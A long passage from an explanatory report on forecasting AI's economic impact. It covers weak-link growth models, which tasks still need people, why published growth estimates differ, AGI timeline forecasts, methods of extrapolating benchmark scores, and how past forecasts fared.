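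People who do the scarce work gain a great deal in this model. In a competitive market, workers earn what an extra unit of their work adds to output. At σ = 0.5, wages for L therefore rise to nearly 2.8 times their starting level as X grows without limit, a larger increase than that of output. The share of income that goes to X falls from 40% towards zero because AI work becomes abundant and cheap. Computers may already have had this effect. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that information technology's share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously.

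The model so far keeps the amount of human work fixed, which is too pessimistic if displaced workers can change jobs. Suppose 100 equally skilled people start with 40 working on X and 60 on L. If AI took over X and those 40 moved to L, L would rise from 1 to 1.67, and the cap on output at σ = 0.5 would rise from 1.67 to 2.78. But a displaced programmer can't become an electrician in a month, so the extra output would take time to arrive.

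### When AI can do the remaining work

The cap depends on how much work is left to people. For σ below 1, it is (1/(1−α))^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, this is one divided by the share of work that AI can't do, measured by the income that work earned at the start. If AI can do 90% of the work, output can rise at most tenfold. Automating another five percentage points doubles that limit to twentyfold, whereas automating the first 40% of the work raises the limit by only two thirds. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

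If AI can do all of L too, the number of people no longer limits L. Both kinds of work can grow together, and ten times as much of each gives ten times the output. The elasticity doesn't affect this result, because it measures how well X makes up for a shortage of L, and L is no longer short.

Economic growth can also increase the supply of AI workers much faster than it increases the supply of people. A firm that earns more can buy more chips and run more agents, which raises its earnings further. Suppose AI equipment does all the work, every $100 of it produces $50 of output a year, and its owners reinvest a fifth of that output. Ignoring wear, the stock of equipment and its output then both grow by 10% a year. If AI researchers keep making the equipment cheaper or better, the growth rate rises. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by researchers at Epoch AI, defines explosive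 growth as about ten times the typical growth rate of today's leading economies.

Energy, land or raw materials might then become the bottleneck. According to the review, such limits exist, but people who raise this objection have not convincingly shown how much growth could happen before the economy reaches them.

The effect on wages would also reverse. Abundant AI raises workers' wages while only people can do L, but once AI can do L too, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the AI costs, unless customers specifically want a person.

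If σ is below 1, even a little essential human work rules out unlimited growth, but the gains can still be very large. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human checking as the ultimate weak link, and argues that if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would prevent a runaway acceleration. Output could still rise a hundredfold before reaching the cap at σ = 0.5, and about sevenfold at σ = 0.3. For most practical purposes, an economy that grew a hundredfold would be closer to full substitution than to the software company that needed more reviewers.

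### Which work still needs people

For agents that work through a computer, L includes everything that people have to do in person. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to classify tasks and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. Jones and Tonetti use a similar figure for cognitive work, about a third of US GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of that pays for cognitive work.

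*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts 62.4% of US employment in cognitive occupations, but it counts whole jobs. That group includes nurses, schoolteachers and sales staff, who do much of their work in person. A perfect drop-in remote worker would therefore leave people with about two thirds of all tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, output would then rise by at most about 50% before displaced workers moved to other jobs.

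Physical work makes up much of the rest. People can cross a cluttered room or handle a wet plate without much thought because evolution shaped those abilities over millions of years, but engineers have had great difficulty building them into machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In May 2026, Shenk wrote in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* that robots still struggled to fold laundry and wash dishes, which any teenager can learn to do. Language models had by then passed medical licensing and bar exams.

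Better robots would probably spread more slowly than better agents, because a company can copy an agent in seconds but somebody has to build every robot. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* notes that manufacturing could remain a bottleneck even if robots' abilities improved as fast as those of language models, and its author knew of no data on whether they do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes physical tasks that machines could do at a very high cost from tasks that no amount of computing would enable them to do. Cheaper computing could eventually move only the first group from L to X.

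In-person care and persuasion are harder to classify. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still run kindergarten classrooms, help patients with dementia through confused nights, and negotiate delicate business deals for at least several decades. Much of a negotiation can take place by message or call, so an agent could do that part now if the other side were willing to negotiate with it. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* suggests that tasks like these may determine a service's quality and could become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them.

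The law reserves some work for people, however capable AI becomes. Shenk says AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to rely on it must still deal with device regulations, malpractice liability, insurers' payment rules and state licensing boards.

A law that requires a responsible person does not set how much work that person can oversee. If AI allowed every radiologist to take proper responsibility for twice as many scans, the effective amount of their work would double. If AI did the same for everyone who does L, the cap on output would double too. Augmenting the bottleneck in this way could matter more than further automating work that AI already does well.

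### The AI system that each growth model assumes

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia reach 18% growth in a single year, according to Shenk. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a similar gap, between less than 2% in ten years and more than 30% every year.

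Acemoglu's estimate depends on a distinction between easy and hard tasks. An easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between the worker's actions and the result. A hard task, such as diagnosing a cough, depends on a lot of context, and it may take some time to find out whether the worker did it well. Acemoglu expects AI to have little effect on hard tasks, because without clear measures of success it can only imitate average human performance. He limits AI's reach to about 5% of output. Models have since become much better at some tasks that are difficult to check, so his account seems to describe a weaker system than those now on sale.

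Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, show how much the result changes with the system. They follow Acemoglu in estimating the productivity gain roughly by multiplication:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, d is the share of the time that people use it for those tasks, and a is the gain from each use, in logarithms. The researchers then work out the effects on investment, wages and unemployment in three scenarios, which they do not present as predictions.

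| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
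| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The multiplication gives a productivity gain of 0.7% in the modest scenario, almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate, and 14% in the extreme one. The extreme gain is twenty times as large in the same model because the AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, it produces about 2.7 times the gain on each, and people use it three times as often. GDP rises more than productivity because firms invest heavily in computers and other equipment.

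Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, so builders and electricians become a bottleneck in the extreme scenario. These workers are scarce relative to everything else, and their wages end up a third higher than without AI. Capable robots would undermine that gain. The researchers end their scenarios at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics.

The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two systems. In Tool World, AI helps human researchers find ideas but never works independently. In Agent World, AI agents can do any work that people do, and each is worth 1 to 10 human workers. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that firms adopt them without friction. He simulated both worlds 1,000 times over the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain assumptions. Growth averaged 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in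 Agent World.

By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with extremely fast growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, it would be about 1.7 times as large. Sytsma acknowledges that faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising, because he defines Tool World as an economy limited by the size of its human population.

Tool World probably also understates what tools can do. Its tools benefit the economy only by speeding up research, and by 2045 they have raised GDP by just 3%. Real AI tools have also increased the output of people who are not researchers, including the developers at the software company that doubled its pull requests.

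Jones and Tonetti model economic growth at different rates of automation. If automation continues much as it has across the US economy since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model is no longer realistic when income becomes infinite, but the two scenarios show how strongly growth depends on the pace of automation. The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual long-run rate, so its dates are probably too early.

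Full substitution has distinctive effects only when it is close. In the slow version, whether AI will eventually be able to do everything hardly matters for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti simulated one future in which machines take over every task, one in which 3% of tasks always need people, and one in between. The three growth paths are indistinguishable until about 2100, because people still do many tasks in all of them.

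Epoch AI's researchers usually assume a more capable system. Their 2023 review considers AI that can do a large part of all economically valuable work, and gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in computing leads to automation, which then pays for more computing. According to its *Impact report 2025*, society in that model could reinvest more than a fifth of its yearly output in AI even while uncertain how much work AI would be able to do. Epoch AI intends the model for qualitative insights, so its growth rates deserve less weight than the mechanism.

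| Model | What AI can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Mostly easy tasks, about 5% of output | Productivity 0.71% higher after ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | Some cognitive work, half of it only with a person | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Most cognitive work, but no physical work | GDP 32.4% higher in 2030 |
| Sytsma, Tool World | Help human researchers | Average growth of 2.0% to 2045 |
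| Sytsma, Agent World | Anything people can do | Average growth of 5.8% to 2045 |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | More tasks each year, at the pace of the past | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | More tasks each year, much faster | Growth near 10% by 2040 |
| Epoch AI, remote work | All remote work | Output at least doubles |
| Epoch AI's 2023 review | A large part of all valuable work | Explosive growth, with about even odds this century |

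The results mostly follow the second column. Charles Jones worked on both the paper in which growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075 and the one with growth of 15.4% in 2030. Both papers assume weak links, with an elasticity of 0.5 or less. The faster growth comes from assuming that AI will take over much more work, much sooner.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) instead attributes the gap largely to disagreement about how much weak links limit growth. Both explanations can be right, because weak links matter only while some work still needs people. Two economists who assume very different elasticities can therefore make similar predictions about a general human substitute that also does physical work, but very different predictions about a drop-in remote worker.

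### Disagreements that remain when the system is the same

Even if forecasters agree to consider an AI that can do all remote work and nothing else, their estimates of its effect on output can differ widely. Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, even infinite productivity on a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. In Epoch AI's article on remote work, output doubles in the most conservative scenario and grows more than tenfold in one that its author considers more likely. If 34% of work is remote, a doubling requires an elasticity of at least 0.63, and a tenfold increase requires about 0.85.

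Jones and Tonetti base their low figure on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because the studies also capture firms moving tasks from people to machines. Epoch AI relies on evidence from the pandemic, when much in-person work moved online. But holding the same meetings by video doesn't show that a thousand times as many meetings would make up for a shortage of nurses. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-written code and human effort, which also supports a low figure.

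Over decades, though, businesses can redesign a service so that it needs less in-person work, as banks did when customers switched from branches to apps. The elasticity could therefore be much higher in the long run than over a few years. No study can measure this for AI yet, because no business has had unlimited remote work to redesign itself around.

Economists also disagree about how quickly firms will adopt an AI that can already do the work. Shenk reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while the OECD's models project barely 0.5. Goldman Sachs expects investors to pay for whatever is profitable, and rules and firms to adapt. The OECD expects regulation, licensing and liability to slow adoption, particularly in health care. Shenk suggests watching heavily regulated fields, where a speedup in AI use would be evidence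 against the OECD's view. A drop-in worker might need fewer changes to a firm's procedures than today's agents do, but it would face the same licensing boards.

The effect of automating research is the most uncertain. Research has bottlenecks of its own, and *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* gives a simple formula for them. If people must still do a fraction r of research tasks, and AI is λ times as productive as people at the others, research speeds up by a factor of

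1 / (r + (1−r)/λ)

If people still do 10% of research tasks (r = 10%) and AI is ten times as productive as people at the rest (λ = 10), research goes about 5.3 times as fast. As long as people do at least 10% of the tasks, even an infinitely productive AI could not make research more than ten times as fast.

Faster research may also take a long time to raise output. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI makes the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. They consider this a lower bound because their model doesn't include research making AI better at automating work. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, research and development arguably contributed only a modest part of productivity growth between 1988 and 2020, so AI might affect the economy mainly by gradually automating ordinary work.

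*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration of growth with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. AI research at Anthropic may already be about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate. This faster research would speed up the whole economy much more if it soon produced robots that could rewire a building than if it mainly produced AI that was better at programming.

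## What published forecasts predict and how trends are extended

The growth models need a date by which AI can do most of the work, and published dates run from 2027 into the next century. Many of these forecasts are about "AGI", but they describe different systems. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027", without describing the system or giving any conditions to check. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to grade this prediction. Benaich does grade his predictions, and he requires one with several conditions to meet all of them. He marked two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

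### What each forecast predicts

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which can do everything the human mind can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expects full AGI three to six years after it.

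Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab with Legg, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, or by about 2028 or 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his estimate earlier in the year was three to five years. His definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

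The two founders' forecasts are several years apart, though their dates look alike, because Hassabis's definition of AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to Legg's minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's estimate would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company's target for its own work, and it covers only one occupation. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes a system that can handle entire research projects autonomously. Fortune (2026) adds that the system would set its own research questions. In September 2026, OpenAI described it as working "under human supervision", which is a little less than full automation.

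OpenAI will also decide whether it has met the target. In September it announced that it had met an earlier target, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before that, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. That is consistent with "under human direction", but an employer might expect an intern to work alone for longer.

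The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids this problem because it defines its milestone by what an employer would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that the leading AI company would keep using for coding even if that meant losing its human software engineers. This definition does test replacement, but only for programmers at one company. Lee reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gave 2028 as the date. The group's timelines have become slightly shorter since then.

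A panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gives a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

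| Forecast | Threshold | Domain | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | What most people can typically do | Cognitive tasks | 50% likely | By 2028 |
| Hassabis, AGI | The full range of human abilities | All cognition, including new physics | No probability given | 2028 or 2029 |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | Advances research under human supervision | AI research | A target that the company judges itself | March 2028 |
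| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Costs at most five times as much as a person, and arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Same | Same | 2047 (median) |

The institute asked the panel for the probability that, before 2100, most of its members would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming that this happens. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

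None of these forecasts gives a date for a general human substitute. The panel's definition is the closest, but it includes systems that cost several times as much as the person they would replace. The survey closed on May 11, before the release of Claude Fable 5 and the autumn's mathematical results, so the panel might well give earlier dates today.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

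Legg's date and the experts' median are about 22 years apart. All the dates in the table could be right, because a system could match most people's thinking in 2027 and still be worse than the best tax lawyers in 2049. Two surveys help show whether different definitions explain the gap.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations. The task question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The occupation question concerned "full automation of labor", which means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The paper gives a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The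 change in wording moved the date by 69 years, although the two should arrive at nearly the same time because an occupation is made of tasks.

One response is to give a range of years instead of a single year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions and reports a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

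The other survey shows how much forecasts depend on who answers. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict what would happen in 2025 and when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Their median arrival date was 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 17 years earlier than the AI researchers' date for a similarly defined milestone. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since the surveys were more than a year apart and models improved in between. But AI Digest recruited participants mainly through X and its own newsletter, which probably attract people who expect fast progress.

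Their 2030 date is also 20 years earlier than the median date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, although the milestone they forecast for 2030 was at least as demanding. It required AI to be better and cheaper at every task, seemingly including physical ones. So a stricter definition does not always come with a later date.

Even experts on the same panel disagree widely when they answer the same question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

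For someone who expects fast progress, definitions matter much less than the 69-year difference suggests. Legg expects AI to go from minimal to full AGI in three to six years. If he expected AGI as the panel defines it to arrive during that period, adopting that definition would move his date to the end of 2033 at the latest, still more than 15 years before the experts' median. Most of the gap between him and the panel would then come from disagreement about the speed of progress. When progress is slow, getting from one threshold to the other can take decades.

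### Extending the automation rate to 90%

Many forecasters start from a trend in test scores instead of a survey. The highest automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, the test of complete freelance projects, rose from 2.5% on October 30, 2025 to 41.3% on November 9, 2026, 12.3 months later.

The simplest method is to extend a straight line. The score rose by 38.8 percentage points, or about 3.15 points a month. At that rate, it would rise the remaining 48.7 points to 90% in 15.5 months, reaching it in late February 2028.

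A straight line eventually passes 100%, which no score can do. A logistic curve never does, because it is S-shaped and flattens near 0% and 100%. It fits the idea that an improvement in a model makes little difference when almost every project is far too hard for it, or when it can already do nearly all of them. To extend the curve, the forecaster converts each score p (as a fraction) into log-odds:

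log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower scores have negative log-odds. A logistic curve becomes a straight line on this scale, so the remaining steps are simple:

1. The log-odds of 2.5% are ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66.
2. The log-odds of 41.3% are ln(0.413/0.587) = −0.35.
3. The rise of 3.31 over 12.3 months gives a slope of about 0.27 a month.
4. The log-odds of 90% are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, which is 2.55 above the latest score.
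5. At 0.27 a month, this takes about 9.5 months and ends in late August 2027.

A third method assumes the score will keep doubling at the same rate. The score doubled about every three months over this period, and at that pace it would reach 90% in February 2027 and pass 100% in March. Hinchcliffe warns that a bounded score may not keep doubling.

The July score of 15.8% is a partial test of the methods. Suppose a forecaster in mid-July had only that score and the original 2.5%.

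| Forecast made in mid-July 2026 | Score on November 9 | Date for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 22% | Mid-2030 |
| Logistic curve | 32% | Late November 2027 |
| Actual score | 41.3% | |

Both methods predicted too low a score, but the logistic curve came much closer. The new score moved the logistic curve's predicted date for reaching 90% by about three months, and the straight line's by more than two years. But this result depends heavily on one model, Claude Fable 5.2. If Anthropic had released it a few weeks later, the best score in early November would have been Claude Opus 5.5's 21.3%, almost exactly what the straight line predicted.

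### Why neither date is a date for replacing workers

A curve drawn through two points always fits them perfectly, so the fit doesn't show how wrong the prediction might be. The table shows how the date predicted by the logistic curve changes under other reasonable assumptions.

| Assumption | Date for 90% |
|---|---|
| The scores and dates above | August 2027 |
| Fable 5.2's true rate is six points higher | July 2027 |
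| Fable 5.2's true rate is six points lower | October 2027 |
| The newer scaffold would have doubled the first score to 5% | November 2027 |
| The first score dates from June 2025, when Manus did most of the work | December 2027 |
| The latest score is Opus 5.5's 21.3% | May 2028 |
| One project in five stays out of reach | Never |

Agents had much more time and money by July 2026 than in 2025, and their scaffold now included a critic. A curve through the scores assumes that gains from such changes will continue at the same rate, but some can happen only once. The Center for AI Safety plans to study the effect of spending in more detail, which would help separate these gains from improvements in the models.

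The remaining projects are also likely to be harder than those the agents have finished. Reaching 90% means completing 216 of the 240 projects, 117 more than Fable 5.2 did, while the whole rise since 2025 was 93 projects. The logistic curve assumes that projects of medium difficulty are common and very hard ones are rare, but nobody knows whether that is true of this collection. If many of the remaining projects need an ability that models still lack, such as playtesting a real-time game, the score could stay below 90% for years, or it could jump when a new model gains that ability.

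If agents did reach 90% in August 2027, clients could get many illustrations, videos and 3D models without hiring a freelancer. They would still have to find the one project in ten that failed. The projects also leave out most of what employees do. An agent could finish all 240 and still be unable to persuade an accountant's client to disclose an awkward debt. The extrapolation therefore gives a rough date for a test score. Forecasting when workers will be replaced also requires estimating how long the rest of the job would take to automate.

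### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have more often underestimated progress on benchmarks than overestimated it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

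The AI Digest participants did better over a shorter period. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
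| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning, with experts at 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

About two thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI had announced that its o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so they had less progress left to predict than the first column suggests. Epoch AI found that many of those who underestimated Cybench scores had argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

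Later forecasts on other tests were much too low. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. In spring 2026, the panel predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be between three and four hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

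The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%.

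In August 2025, Todd, who writes about AI and took part in the institute's panel, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September. He blames part of his error on thinking linearly, without fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. These two rises are also nearly equal in log-odds, adding about 0.7 and 0.8. But near the top, a rise from 90% to about 95% adds roughly 0.7 too, so a forecaster should not expect another doubling.

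Forecasters have also underestimated some effects outside the tests. The AI Digest participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Public predictions that AI would soon replace workers have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted four as misses. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a small sample, the tracker deliberately chooses the loudest predictions, and whether agents "joined the workforce" in 2025 is debatable. Still, a forecaster could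 have predicted the benchmarks correctly and been badly wrong about radiologists.

The benchmark record provides little support for any particular AGI date. The AI Digest participants were about right on benchmarks, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to conclude from this that AI is on track for their median date of 2030. Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected them sooner. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about how much those scores reveal about AI's ability to do everything else.

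## Choosing between the present systems and an idealised successor

Suppose a professional body asks how likely it is that American employers will have at least 20% fewer accountants in 2031 than in 2026. One forecaster makes a present-system forecast by studying today's agents, estimating how much they will improve, and working out how many firms will use them. Another makes a successor forecast by estimating when a general human substitute, of whatever design, will arrive and what firms will do with it. The first forecaster might answer 10% and the second 60%, even if they agree about everything today's models can do.

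### The case for present systems

Researchers can measure how often a present system completes a tax assignment, how long an accountant takes to check the work, and how many firms pay for the system. Forecasters can learn within a year or two whether their predictions about such things were right and correct their methods, as Todd did after underestimating progress on FrontierMath. A forecast about a system that nobody has built may take decades to judge, and people may still disagree about whether the system has arrived.

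Slow adoption is another reason to start from present systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about their argument, quotes their view that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". Narayanan divides the process into stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI. Some people adopt the products early, but users adapt what they do to the technology only later. Tests of models measure progress at the first stage and reveal little about whether the products are useful.

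If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a breakthrough in 2029 would hardly affect the number of accountants in 2031. Most of the change by then would come from methods that already exist, so a forecast based on present systems would capture it.

Some evidence supports them. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, report that firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI, a pattern that does not hold for robotics or specialised software. A firm apparently has to be good at reorganising its work before AI is worth having. In May 2026, Shenk cited US Census Bureau data that put AI use below 10% in most sectors.

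*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of what they say about unreliable models and slow adoption, but objects that they use it to play down AI's impact. The objection is fair for the long run, because slow adoption delays an effect without necessarily making it smaller. It also matters who has to adopt the technology. Thousands of accounting firms would have to change before the number of accountants fell by a fifth, whereas a handful of AI companies could speed up AI research on their own, and they already use their own models heavily.

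### The case for the successor

A forecast that leaves out the successor assumes that the developers trying to build one will fail or take a long time. Forecasters often make this assumption without stating it. In his conference notes, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, complains that most academic forecasts assume no growth in AI's capabilities. He cites Acemoglu's estimate and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of about 1% a year, both of which he says effectively extrapolate from what AI could do at the time.

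Cunningham wants forecasters to say how they expect capabilities to change and what will follow. He argues, "If we don't have an explicit theory then we're using an implicit theory." He compares the situation to early 2020, when a government deciding on a lockdown needed a clear idea of what would happen without one, not just a count of current COVID cases.

He knew of only two very concrete economic forecasts for AGI. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, US output triples over 15 years, and wages rise a little before collapsing when AI has automated everything. In the other, from Epoch AI's GATE model, full automation arrives in 2034, after world output has grown tenfold, and wages rise dramatically at first, then collapse at some point after full automation. Anyone who studied only the early years of either forecast would conclude that AI raises wages, and extending that trend would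 eventually get both the direction and the size of the change in wages wrong.

In a later draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) asks what would happen "if computers could literally do all the things that humans could do", including physical work through robots. He supposes that the United States starts with 100 million AIs, each able to do one person's work, and that their number doubles every year. The starting number is roughly one AI for every advanced AI chip likely to exist in 2030.

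In a standard model where labour earns two thirds of income, doubling all labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. The AIs would at first work alongside about 170 million people, so the first doubling of their number would raise output by only 23%. As the AIs came to outnumber people, the yearly increase would approach 59%. Cunningham roughly estimates the increase at a third a year, and he expects output to double almost every year once firms have also built more equipment.

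He also replies to the argument from slow adoption. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a pace that would take about 20 years to halve a fixed gap. If potential output doubles every year, actual output still nearly triples in five years. This result depends almost entirely on the yearly doubling and on one chip doing the work of one person, neither of which is certain. Still, his example shows that slow adoption alone would not necessarily keep the effects of a true general substitute small.

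Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour, such as accountants, and capital, such as machines. A general substitute for human workers would have features of both, which can make it hard to think about. It could learn new jobs and start new businesses as people do, so the amount of work available to it would not be fixed. It would also be made in factories, as machines are, and would probably become cheaper as companies made more of it. Economists who think of it purely as capital will tend to imagine a better tool that still needs a person to use it. That assumption about technology is reasonable for most of today's agents, but forecasters who rely on it should state it at the start.

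Many economists now take the possibility seriously. In July 2026, Korinek, Cunningham and two colleagues organised a statement that begins "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." More than 200 people signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios reported a few days later that the number was approaching 2,000. The signatories include Tyler Cowen, whom Cunningham had listed among those who expect AGI without great upheaval. They say only that this "may" happen, and Korinek told Fortune that it was "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next" (Lichtenberg 2026, *We are driving in the fog*). He has argued that economists should analyse transformative AI despite this uncertainty because the potential consequences are so large (NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*).

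### What each forecast gets wrong

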